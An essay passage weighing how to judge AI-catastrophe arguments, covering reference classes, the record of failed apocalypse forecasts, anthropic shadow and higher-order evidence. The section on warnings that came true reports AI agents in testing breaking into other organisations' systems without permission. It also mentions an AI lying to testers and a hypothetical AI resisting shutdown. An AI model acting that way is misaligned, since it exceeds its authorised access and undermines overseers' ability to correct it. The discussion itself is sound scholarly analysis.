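The assumption that the chance stays constant is doubtful too. *Memetic Judo #1* describes Connor Leahy's idea that each technology has a "blast radius", the amount of harm it can do through malice or accident. An accident in an explosives factory can destroy a city block, while a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. If technologies keep getting more powerful, earlier ones are a poor guide to the danger of later ones. Landau-Taylor accepts that the power to destroy keeps growing, but points out that this doesn't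 show whether to expect an apocalypse in five years or five hundred.

Many AI-risk arguments claim only that there is a serious chance of catastrophe, and a single case in which none occurs is little evidence against such a claim. If twenty independent warnings each correctly put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that no disaster followed. With 100 such warnings, that chance drops below 1 per cent. So a record without disasters can count against moderate warnings as well as extreme ones, but it has to be long to be much evidence against the moderate ones.

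### Choosing a reference class

Ruth's estimate depends on which predictions she counts. If she includes religious prophecies, she can easily find a thousand failures, and Laplace's rule then gives about a 0.1 per cent chance that the next prediction will come true. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* tries to answer an argument by Ryan Briggs, who points out that people have often predicted the end of the world at the hands of super-beings. He thinks AI-risk claims match messianic prophecies so closely that the resemblance would be at least an exceptional coincidence.

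Briggs finds another possible explanation for the resemblance underrated. If a real danger is strange and hard to describe, people may fall back on stories they already know. Religious prophecies are also based on revelation or sacred texts. Their failure shows that these are bad ways to predict the future, but it helps little in judging a prediction based on how computer systems behave. Landau-Taylor excludes religious movements from his history because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia rather than technology to bring ruin.

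Warnings by a field's own scientists seem closer to the AI case. *On AI Doom* looks for past fears of human extinction that scientists took seriously, and finds very few:

- Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it wouldn't.
- Biologists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974, but they weren't really worried about extinction, and they soon replaced the pause with safety rules.
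- Members of the public feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole, but experts didn't.
- Some people expect global warming to cause extinction, but climate experts generally don't.

Only the long fear of nuclear war seems comparable to the fear of AI. With one failed prediction and no successful ones, Laplace's rule gives the next prediction a 1 in 3 chance of coming true. Colin shouldn't put much weight on this estimate. The rule gives 1 in 2 when there are no cases at all, so an estimate from one case mostly reflects the assumption that every probability was equally plausible to begin with. If he relied on such estimates, he could make any new technology look dangerous by putting it in a small enough class.

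Another option is to compare AI with a new species. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) used several reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Range of estimates |
|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas | 0 to 0.06 per cent |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6 per cent |
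| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 to 67 per cent |

The estimates for inventions come from a rule much like Laplace's, and they vary because it is unclear which inventions would have seemed threatening. The high estimate corresponds to about seven such inventions and the low one to about eighty.

The estimates for species vary even more. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff doesn't know of any extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives a rate of about 6 per cent, and averaging over roughly 450 primate species gives about 0.1 per cent. Someone else could claim a base rate close to 100 per cent because every other human species has disappeared.

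Critics call this "reference class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the overall range is still informative. His priors for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and most of his classes don't support a probability of doom above one half. He describes the work as a rough, non-academic exercise and encourages readers to adjust the results.

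That reply works against someone who is nearly certain of doom and against someone who thinks the chance is zero. But the top of his range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, and nobody can choose between the two without a view about what AI is like. Ruth can group AI with earlier technologies only if it resembles them more than it resembles a new species. AI-risk arguments are partly about what AI resembles, so she has to consider some of their content to choose a reference class.

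### Predictions that nobody could survive to record

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any surviving list of extinction predictions will therefore contain only failures, however skilled the forecasters were.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model of this effect. Let P be the chance that a certain catastrophe happened during some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Then the chance that it happened, given that people are here to ask, is:

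PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

If a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening and observers have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, the probability that it happened, given that observers survived, is about 9 per cent. Survivors who look back will usually find fewer catastrophes than the true risk would suggest, and if nobody can survive one, they will find none. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* adds that, for all anyone knows, people who predict doomsday may be very good at predicting it.

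This goes too far. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas agrees that people could never find such a catastrophe in their past, but argues that this doesn't bias estimates of the risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the correction, though with extreme uncertainty.

Critics of the correction may be right that humanity's survival is evidence of safety. A patient about to have an operation might think he is equally likely to be in a hospital where 1 per cent of patients die or one where 50 per cent do. He could never observe his own death, but he is almost twice as likely to wake up in the safer hospital. If he wakes up, he should therefore be about 66 per cent confident that he is there. Defenders of the correction would say that survival is not an ordinary observation, because it is a condition of observing anything. But that doesn't seem to change what the patient should conclude,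 and if it doesn't, it shouldn't change what we conclude from humanity's survival.

Even so, surviving one danger is only weak evidence that the risk was small, and it provides little evidence about a danger humanity hasn't faced yet.

Smaller catastrophes avoid this problem because people survive to record them. Ruth would therefore do better to count predictions of disasters that kill millions, since the record can include predictions that came true. Near misses can also leave traces. One reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* pointed out that scientists know of few or no occasions when an asteroid or supervolcano almost wiped out humanity, which is some evidence that such disasters are rare.

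### Warnings that were partly right or that people acted on

The war Baldwin predicted killed around 7 per cent of Europe's population, and close to 40 per cent in the worst-hit regions. Landau-Taylor counts his prediction as a failure because civilisation survived, and because the Thirty Years' War killed a similar share of Europeans with pikes and muskets. That is fair if Baldwin was predicting the end of civilisation. But Cappelen and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean AI killing millions of people, and by that standard the warnings of the 1930s were correct. Baldwin was less accurate about the means, since bullets and artillery shells did most of the killing.

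Other predictions haven't really been tested. One is the claim that a nuclear war would end civilisation, since no large nuclear war has happened. Landau-Taylor has separate reasons to doubt the theory of nuclear winter. For example, he says smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models predicted. Those are reasons to reject the theory, but the absence of a nuclear war is not one. Similarly, the fact that AI hasn't destroyed humanity is little evidence of what a much more powerful AI would do.

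Sometimes people prevent a disaster because someone warned them. Landau-Taylor himself says that wealthy countries brought pollution under control with filters, cleaner landfills and new laws, and replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo lists four warnings that had wide expert support. He thinks the overpopulation warning was false, while those about the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war were mostly true but led people to act. He admits he wrote the list from memory and that his interpretations are subjective.

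This defence can be too convenient, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked. One can test that claim by looking at what happened where nobody acted. Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, is a mixed case. *On AI Doom* says that the danger was overblown, but also that organisations spent an estimated 300 to 600 billion dollars on repairs, without which many systems would have failed.

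If people did avert many past disasters, Ruth has some reason to be optimistic, since they may avert this one too, but she has no reason to ignore the warning. A town that repairs its bridges whenever an inspector complains will have very few collapses, and it would be foolish to fire the inspector because the predicted collapses didn't happen.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner investigated how often regulators react to dangers that don't exist. Of 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, about a third involved real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

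They infer that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. Their method can't support this, because they counted a false alarm only if regulators acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no danger. They therefore left out the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticised an earlier report of the same 88 cases for labelling many highly uncertain risks as real. The study shows that a scare can be listed as a false alarm without being one, but it doesn't give a base rate for warnings in general.

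### The coffee argument

Some people make the track-record argument with a single example. One popular version, nicknamed the "coffeepocalypse", is that people once worried about coffee and it turned out fine, so AI will too. As stated, this is a terrible argument, because the same reasoning would show that AI is a fish, since somebody once wrongly denied that a halibut is one. The history is also doubtful, because rulers feared that coffee houses would encourage revolution, and the coffee houses arguably did.

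One way to try to improve the argument is to treat coffee as an existence proof that a worry can be mistaken. But hardly anyone denies this, and one example doesn't show how often worries are mistaken, so it isn't a reason to expect that another worry will be.

The example might instead remind listeners of the other false alarms they know about, such as the panic over violent video games. But someone else can remind them of dangers that people didn't worry about enough, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. To decide which examples to go by, listeners would need to know whether false alarms are more common than neglected dangers.

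Finally, the coffee example provides almost no evidence, even as one case among many. People who make this argument choose coffee because it supports their conclusion, and they could have found such an example whether false alarms were common or rare, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It would be a small piece of evidence if they had picked a past worry at random.

The sceptic's best reply is to drop the coffee example and survey past warnings systematically, deciding which ones count before checking how they turned out and then including all of them. Landau-Taylor gets closer to this than most, because he tries to cover every technological apocalypse that the public widely feared after 1918. His rule still favours the sceptic somewhat, because it keeps warnings about tobacco and pandemics off his main list. Those warnings either weren't about the end of civilisation or never caused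 widespread public fear.

### Ridiculous, therefore unlikely

Most people who dismiss AI doom probably do so because it sounds ridiculous to them, not because they have a list of past predictions in mind. Parts of this reaction can still make a respectable argument.

The total value of what people consume has kept growing for about 12,000 years despite wars, plagues and famines, and on a suitable graph the growth is close to a straight line. Extinction would end this trend, so the trend seems to be evidence that humanity will survive. A clever theory might predict that the trend will break, but such theories often fail in unforeseen ways, and when one fails it is reasonable to go back to expecting the trend to continue.

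The trend is less reassuring than it looks. That straight line represents a curve that reaches infinity around 2047, so it can't describe the world after that. The trend also measures production, which machines might continue without people. America's population of horses and mules grew along with its economy until engines replaced the animals.

Ruth's phrase "science fiction" also has some merit. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, 100 good and 900 bad, and films use a tenth of each kind. Ruth hears about all the good ideas because people discuss them seriously, but she hears about bad ones only if they are in a film. She therefore knows 100 ideas that appear in films, of which only ten are good, and 90 that don't, all of which are good. For her, an idea's appearance in a film is strong evidence against it, even though filmmakers are no more likely to choose bad ideas than good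 ones.

This works only if Ruth doesn't know how else she might have heard of an idea. In the example, she hears bad ideas only through films, so if she would have heard about AI risk from scientists anyway, it must be one of the good ideas. In real life, scientists discuss bad ideas too. But once she knows that scientists take an idea seriously, its appearance in a film should hardly count against it.

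### Warnings that came true

Colin can also argue from history. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who worries about extinction, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. As an argument that superintelligence is possible, this has the same fault as the coffee argument. It shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but they were right about perpetual motion.

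*On AI Doom* uses the Covid pandemic as an example. Experts had warned for decades that the world was unprepared, and in 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks for an outbreak that might require 3.5 billion. The example is a good reason not to reject a warning just because the disaster is hard to imagine. But pandemics had happened many times before, so the experts had a base rate, and people who warn about AI don't have one.

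A better argument for Colin is that sceptics have repeatedly underestimated AI itself. They said that computers would never master Go or hold a natural conversation, and computers now do both. This record supports the first premise of the core argument, that AI will become very powerful. It has little bearing on whether AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals, or whether people will be able to correct those systems.

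Enthusiasts have a poor record too. AI researchers have more than once believed they were close to general intelligence, only for progress to stall and funding to dry up. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. It also cites Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth usually levels off and estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Both men fitted a curve to the past and trusted it too much, though Modis said his figure was only notional. Neither mistake is much evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

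Some forecasts are hard to score. Readers of *AI 2027*, an influential scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, took its title as a prediction. Its authors replied that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates. Landau-Taylor complains that careful forecasters are never publicly proven wrong. This is a little unfair, because an honest but uncertain forecaster should give a range. But forecasters who never say what would count as a failure can't claim a good track record.

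The most direct evidence for Colin comes from the AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission. People who warn about AI had long predicted that capable systems would do things their developers hadn't authorised, so they can fairly count this as a correct prediction. The disclosures should also change the mind of anyone who thought such behaviour happened only in films.

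The incidents are weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Suppose Ruth thinks there was a 90 per cent chance of seeing such incidents by now if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and a 60 per cent chance if it won't, because complicated software often misbehaves. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so if she put the chance of catastrophe at 17 per cent before she heard about the incidents, she should now put it at about 23 per cent.

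Some of the break-ins happened because the companies had set up their tests badly, which suggests ordinary engineering mistakes as much as a conflict of goals. The break-ins also don't settle whether people can correct a dangerous system. OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible only after the attack was over, which is worrying, but it was then able to contain them. An agent that kept escaping despite determined attempts to shut it down would be much stronger evidence, because the core argument's third premise predicts exactly that.

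## Higher-order evidence and distrust of one's own judgement

Each of these calculations needs a likelihood ratio, which Ruth has to estimate herself, and she might doubt that she can. Suppose she finally reads an AI-risk argument carefully and finds every step convincing. Most people would expect her to move towards the conclusion. But she could instead leave her credence unchanged, reasoning that a clever writer can make almost anything sound right to her.

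The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends this response in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed obviously correct. He then read several rounds of rebuttals and counter-rebuttals, and each seemed obviously correct too. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and each theory seemed practically proven, though they couldn't all be true. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now ignores his own reaction to unorthodox arguments about it and believes the professors.

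### What being convinced is worth

Alexander's reasoning is sound if false arguments convince him exactly as often as true ones. How much Ruth should learn from being convinced depends on how close she is to that condition. Suppose she starts with a 5 per cent credence that there is a serious chance of catastrophe, then reads an argument for it that she finds convincing.

| Chance the argument convinces her if its conclusion is true | Chance it convinces her if its conclusion is false | Likelihood ratio | Her new credence |
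|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 1 | 5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 1.5 | about 7 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 30 per cent | 3 | about 14 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 per cent | 10 | about 34 per cent |

She stays at 5 per cent even in the first row, so Alexander goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit the slightest possibility that such an argument is right.

The same figures determine what Ruth should think if the argument doesn't convince her. If the chances are 90 and 30 per cent, failing to be convinced should lower her credence from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If both are 90 per cent, it should change nothing. So she can't hold both that being convinced would have meant nothing and that the argument must be nonsense because it failed to convince her.

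Ruth can estimate how often false arguments convince her by doing as Alexander did and reading theories of which at most one can be true. If she reads ten and eight convince her, at least seven of those eight are false, so more than three-quarters of the false theories convinced her. The journalist Sigal Samuel has a little evidence of this kind about herself, since she found both the case for AI doom and the case for AI as a normal technology compelling.

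### The person and the field

Alexander still trusts his own reason on most subjects, except when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks the average uneducated person should be more cautious than he is. So "I can't trust arguments" is too general, and Ruth needs to know how well she judges arguments of a particular kind.

AI-risk arguments combine several kinds of claim. A machine-learning researcher can probably tell a good claim about how AI systems learn from a bad one, but may be no better than Ruth at judging whether a superhuman system would compete with people for resources. If Ruth has worked in a bank, she may be better than the researcher at judging whether companies skip safety checks when a rival is ahead. She could then give some weight to her reaction to the racing argument and none to her reaction to arguments about superintelligence.

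Some premises require hardly any judgement to check. Ruth doesn't have to follow a long chain of reasoning to find out whether AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. If she learns of such a break-in from an argument, she can check that it happened and update on it, even if she ignores how persuasive the rest of the argument feels.

Ruth's distrust of her own judgement also applies to arguments that AI is safe. If she can't tell good arguments about superintelligence from bad ones, a convincing case that engineers will keep it under control should move her no more than a convincing case that they won't. She stays at 5 per cent whichever she reads, and Colin, if he is an equally poor judge and started at 60 per cent, stays at 60. The policy preserves whatever view a person already had, and Alexander points out that in some circles the claim that sounds weird is "astrology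 doesn't work". To justify a low credence, Ruth needs some other reason, such as the record of failed predictions.

One reader of Alexander's essay, a law student, had researched the history of eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, without giving reasons. The student admits that Butler may just have been lucky. A judge who already favoured sterilisation and ignored clever arguments would have continued to favour it.

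Alexander thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. If everyone had ignored unfamiliar arguments about AI in 2000, nobody would have worked on its dangers, whether or not those dangers were real.

Doctors are cautious about new evidence but can still be persuaded by it. Alexander defends their habit of ignoring exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated them and somebody has combined the results. People could treat experiments on AI systems the same way and wait for a second laboratory to find the same deceptive behaviour. But arguments about systems that don't exist yet can't be checked this way until those systems exist.

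### Evidence about the reasoner

Philosophers' more general theory of when self-doubt should change a belief uses the idea of a defeater, which is something that takes away a person's justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence for the belief doesn't support it. For example, if a wall looks red, a reliable decorator's statement that he painted it white rebuts the belief that it is red, while the discovery that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts that belief. If Colin became more worried because of a report that an AI system lied to its testers, learning that the testers had told it to lie gives him an undercutting defeater.

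Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a different kind of defeat, using the example of a man who volunteers to test a drug that ruins 80 per cent of people's ability to solve logic puzzles. Those affected feel normal but almost always get the answers wrong. Before he takes any pills, he is given a coffee and a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? He is extremely confident that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the coffee contained the drug.

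Christensen thinks the man should become much less confident in his answer, even if he is one of the lucky 20 per cent and reasoned perfectly. He would be unreasonable to bet heavily on it. If he had been working out a dose for a critically ill patient, he would be wrong to write the prescription before somebody else had checked his calculation.

The facts about Ferdinand still guarantee the answer, but Christensen concludes that the man has to "bracket" his original reasoning, or set it aside at least partly. Otherwise he could argue that his answer is correct, that the drug makes people answer wrongly, and that he must therefore be immune. The experimenters' videos might well show drugged people making the same argument. Similarly, Colin can't answer doubts about his judgement by saying that he must be a good judge because he saw that the AI-risk arguments were right.

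Higher-order evidence affects people differently. A friend who drank none of the coffee can remain certain that Ferdinand is not a bull. So if Ruth ignores an argument because she is a poor judge of it, she hasn't found a flaw in it, and a better judge has no reason to follow her example.

Higher-order evidence also affects beliefs regardless of what they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports Joshua DiPaolo's observation that a red lamp gives people a reason to doubt that a wall is red, but no reason to doubt that it isn't red. The drug would have given the man the same reason to doubt any answer he reached. This is why Ruth can't treat her poor judgement as a reason to doubt only the arguments that frighten her.

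### Back to the prior, not to fifty-fifty

The encyclopedia's main example is a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without making the pilot feel confused. Pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

Aisha's confidence that she has enough fuel should take base rates into account. Suppose she knew before doing the calculation that 90 per cent of planes on this route carry enough fuel. If pilots at this altitude are as likely to conclude "enough" when it is false as when it is true, her calculation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should go back to 90 per cent. She should probably still turn round, because a 10 per cent chance of running out of fuel over the Pacific is far too high. A rule that Roger White discusses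 would instead make her 50 per cent confident, because it sets a person's credence equal to how reliable she expected her conclusion to be, without adjusting for the base rate.

A reader who judges AI-risk arguments no better than a coin toss should return to the probability of catastrophe she held before reading them. She has no reason to put it at one half. If she started at 5 per cent, rose to 60 after reading a brilliant essay and then learned that essays of this kind always impress her, she should go back to 5. Likewise, a reader who fell from 60 per cent to 5 after reading a brilliant reassurance should go back to 60 if she learns that such reassurances always impress her.

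### Whether self-doubt has to change the belief

Some philosophers deny that Aisha should become less confident about the fuel. Her gauges and maps still support her conclusion, and hypoxia has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. Lasonen-Aarnio (2014), in *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat*, argues that if this kind of defeat exists, the correct rules of reasoning sometimes conflict, requiring a person both to believe something and to suspend judgement about it.

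Changing the rule to "follow the evidence unless you have reason to think you have misread it" does not remove the conflict, because a person can also have reason to think she has misapplied that exception. Each further exception would have the same problem. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that we should give up the idea that higher-order evidence defeats beliefs in this way.

Her alternative, known as level-splitting, treats what Aisha should believe about the fuel and what she should believe about her own reasoning as separate questions. On this view, Aisha should be confident that she has enough fuel, because her gauges support that conclusion. She should also think her evidence probably doesn't support it, because of the risk of hypoxia.

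Critics object that this makes Aisha epistemically akratic, meaning that she believes something while thinking her evidence doesn't justify it. They compare this to weakness of will, in which a person does what she thinks she shouldn't. Sophie Horowitz points out an odd consequence. If Aisha made ten flights like this one, trusting her answer each time and recording it as correct, she could conclude from her perfect record that hypoxia never affects her, without having checked any of the answers.

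Akrasia isn't always so unreasonable, though. Chloe, for example, glances at a clock with no markings and thinks the hand is probably at 20 minutes past, but could be at 19 or 21. Her confidence in 20 is about right if the hand is at 20, and too high if it is at 19 or 21. She can therefore work out that her confidence may be too high and can't be too low, yet several philosophers think that confidence is perfectly reasonable. The fuel case seems worse because Aisha has a specific reason to think that something has gone wrong with her, while Chloe is just looking at a clock that is hard to read.

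A third group, the steadfasters, think that if Aisha reasoned correctly, she should remain confident in both her conclusion and her reasoning. This avoids akrasia, but ignoring a warning about lack of oxygen looks dogmatic.

The dispute is still open. Agolli (2026) describes the same three positions in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a paper about AI systems that check their own work. Agolli points out that a ban on akrasia forbids believing something while judging that belief unjustified, but doesn't specify which to give up, so Aisha could comply by dropping either the belief or the judgement. Agolli also argues that doubt about one's reasoning can be a good reason to check a conclusion but not a good enough reason to abandon it.

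This dispute matters less for Ruth than one might expect, because level-splitters and steadfasters defend only people who assessed the evidence correctly, and she doesn't know whether she did. Lasonen-Aarnio herself criticises people who ignore credible warnings about their own reasoning, because that habit usually has bad results even when a particular belief is justified. Miriam Schoenfield similarly distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave at 10:30 but is always late should plan to leave at 10:00. Likewise, Ruth's policy for reading arguments should allow for the mistakes she is likely to make.

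### Knowing that an argument is misleading

So far, Ruth has left her credence unchanged because she can't judge the argument. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl offers a stronger reason for doing so. Someone who knows that a conclusion is false also knows that any argument for it is misleading, and Fantl thinks that a person can keep this knowledge even when they can't answer the argument. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if someone has spent time on it, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw.

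People can sometimes know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw in the argument for it. Most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they know that things move. A murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon may not know how they got there, but still knows who committed the murder. Fantl extends the point to controversial beliefs. For example, someone can know that vaccines don't cause autism without having read everything that opponents of vaccination have written or being able to refute it all.

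He supports this with a version of Bayes' theorem. Let M be the claim that an argument is misleading and AF the fact that it is apparently flawless:

P(M given AF) = P(AF given M) × P(M) / P(AF)

If misleading arguments of this kind often seem flawless to Ruth, P(AF given M) is close to P(AF), so the fact that this one seems flawless barely changes her confidence that it is misleading. Suppose she starts out 95 per cent confident that it is misleading, and such arguments seem flawless to her 90 per cent of the time if their conclusion is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. Her confidence falls to about 86 per cent, which may be too low to count as knowledge. If she had started at 99.9 per cent, her confidence would fall only to 99.7 per cent.

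Fantl concludes that ignorance can help a person keep knowledge. An expert who can't find the flaw in an argument in her own field should be worried, because she usually finds flaws where they exist, whereas an amateur should expect to miss them. In *Let Me Think About It More*, Ballantyne (2024) questions whether amateurs have this advantage. Fantl seems right that the amateur should update less, but amateurs often also have weaker support for their own view, so they may not have had any knowledge to keep.

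If Ruth sets aside her opponents' arguments because she might be wrong about them, she seems to have the same reason to set aside her own. Fantl answers that she may keep relying on her own evidence if she is competent to judge it but not competent to judge theirs. A mother who spent the evening at home with her son can reasonably reject a complicated statistical argument that he was across town, because she can recognise her son but can't assess the statistics. Ruth is rarely in that position with AI, because her reasons for expecting no catastrophe are usually analogies and forecasts, as are many of her opponents' reasons.

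Fantl also warns that people who find a flaw are often seeing a mistake that isn't there, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that protects existing beliefs. If Ruth would find an apparent mistake in 90 per cent of misleading AI-risk arguments and in 80 per cent of those with true conclusions, finding one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so it should barely reassure her. Colin should be just as cautious about the mistakes he finds in reassuring arguments.

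### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's view resembles the conclusion of a paradox that philosophers usually attribute to Saul Kripke, and that Gilbert Harman published in 1973:

1. If someone knows that Tom stole the book, any evidence that he didn't is misleading.
2. People should disregard evidence that they know is misleading.
3. So someone who knows that Tom stole the book should disregard all future evidence that he didn't.

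The conclusion is absurd, since nobody earns a right to ignore every later witness just by having had good evidence once.

Harman's reply, now the standard one, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose a librarian is 98 per cent confident that Tom stole the book, and that this is enough for her to know it. A witness then says that Tom was in another city, and this testimony is 20 times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. Her confidence falls to about 71 per cent. She no longer knows that Tom is the thief, so she no longer knows that the witness is misleading her. Once she has heard the testimony, therefore, the second step no longer justifies her in ignoring it.

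Another reply rejects the second step. People who know something usually can't tell themselves apart from people who are confident and wrong, so a habit of disregarding evidence because they think they already know the answer would do a lot of harm. Fantl accepts the step, at least in ordinary situations, so he can't use this reply.

Fantl accepts Harman's view but thinks it leaves room for his own. The librarian had no particular reason to expect a witness who would clear Tom. If a person already expects clever arguments against what she knows, meeting one may change little. Fantl compares such a person to Sam Gamgee in *The Lord of the Rings*, who sees trouble at home in a magic mirror and wants to abandon his journey. Galadriel reminds him that he knew there might be trouble at home when he decided to go on.

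This point applies to AI too. Ruth already knows that intelligent people argue for AI doom, so finding that one of them argues well shouldn't shock her, just as an eloquent sceptic shouldn't shock Colin. But the content of the argument can still surprise her. If she expected only thought experiments and finds a well-documented case of an AI system resisting shutdown, she has learned something she hadn't already allowed for.

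### Whether anyone knows that AI won't cause a catastrophe

Ruth can use Fantl's argument only if she already knows that there is no serious chance of catastrophe. Feeling sure of this isn't enough, and Fantl doesn't claim that it is.

He does think a feeling of obviousness can sometimes produce knowledge, for example when it sums up a lifetime of experience. Someone who finds it obvious that mind-reading doesn't exist has spent decades among people who show no sign of it. Ruth may find it just as obvious that machines won't wipe out humanity, but she has never lived in a world with machines more capable than people. Her experience so far would have been the same whether or not such machines are dangerous.

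Ruth's other sources don't seem good enough either. People who know that vaccines don't cause autism can rely on large studies and on agreement among the relevant scientists, but AI experts are divided. The record of failed predictions could give Ruth a low prior, but she would have to defend her choice of reference class. Even a very low probability may not be enough for knowledge. Many philosophers deny that someone holding a lottery ticket knows before the draw that it will lose, even though the odds against it are millions to one.

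Someone might know that a narrower claim is false. An engineer who has examined a particular chatbot and found that it can't run programs or contact other computers may well know that it won't take over a power station tonight. She can then dismiss an argument that it will, even if she can't immediately find the flaw in it. But her knowledge comes from examining that chatbot, and it doesn't extend to systems that nobody has built.

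Colin has the same difficulty. If he knew there was a serious chance of catastrophe, he could ignore reassuring arguments he can't answer. But he has read nothing, and the scientists he admires disagree with others who are also well qualified. Perhaps a researcher who has studied dangerous systems closely does know this, but Colin can't use that defence merely because he has reached the same conclusion.

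### How far to move

Most readers don't know exactly how good their judgement is. Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be a fairly good judge, whom false arguments convince 30 per cent of the time, or a hopeless one, whom they convince 90 per cent of the time. True arguments convince her 90 per cent of the time in either case. On average, false ones convince her 60 per cent of the time, so when an argument convinces her, she should raise her probability that it is true from 5 per cent to about 7. She should still update, but by less than a reader who trusted her own judgement would.

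She shouldn't apply the same ratio to every further argument. If a weakness for confident writers made the first argument seem flawless, it will probably do the same for the second, so ten convincing essays that share a fault might provide little more evidence than one.

Confident endorsement would take much more. Even a very good judge, who finds only 9 per cent of false arguments convincing, would move from 5 per cent to just 34 per cent after one convincing argument. That justifies serious concern, but not asserting the conclusion. Denial is even harder to justify on these grounds, because distrust of her own judgement can at most leave Ruth where she started.

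Her starting point may also be in doubt. If her 5 per cent came from a base rate, she can keep it after learning that she is a poor judge of arguments. If it came from her own sense of what sounds plausible, she has reason to distrust that sense too, and may be unable to defend any particular figure. She could then reasonably suspend judgement about how likely catastrophe is until she has better evidence. She could look for evidence that depends less on her taste in arguments, for example by asking people on both sides what they expect the next generation of AI systems to do, writing down the answers and seeing who is right.

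## Judging arguments by who makes them and how they spread

Ruth can also doubt an argument because of where it came from. She may suspect that people who warn about AI have borrowed the idea from religion, or that she keeps hearing their arguments only because they work hard to spread them. Colin may suspect that people who call AI safe believe it only because they want it to be true. Suspicions like these are sometimes a good reason to give a belief less weight, but they can also be irrelevant.

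### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* defines the fallacy as trying to discredit a claim because of its origin when the origin is irrelevant. Boudry discusses the example of objecting to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The objection fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and people would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

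Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe the mistake as confusing discovery with justification. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. That may be how he discovered the structure, but chemists accept it because of experiments.

A debunking argument also appeals to the origin of a belief, but it can be a good argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives it two premises:

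1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth.

If both premises are true, the belief is unjustified. The simplest case is a person who decides what to believe by tossing a coin.

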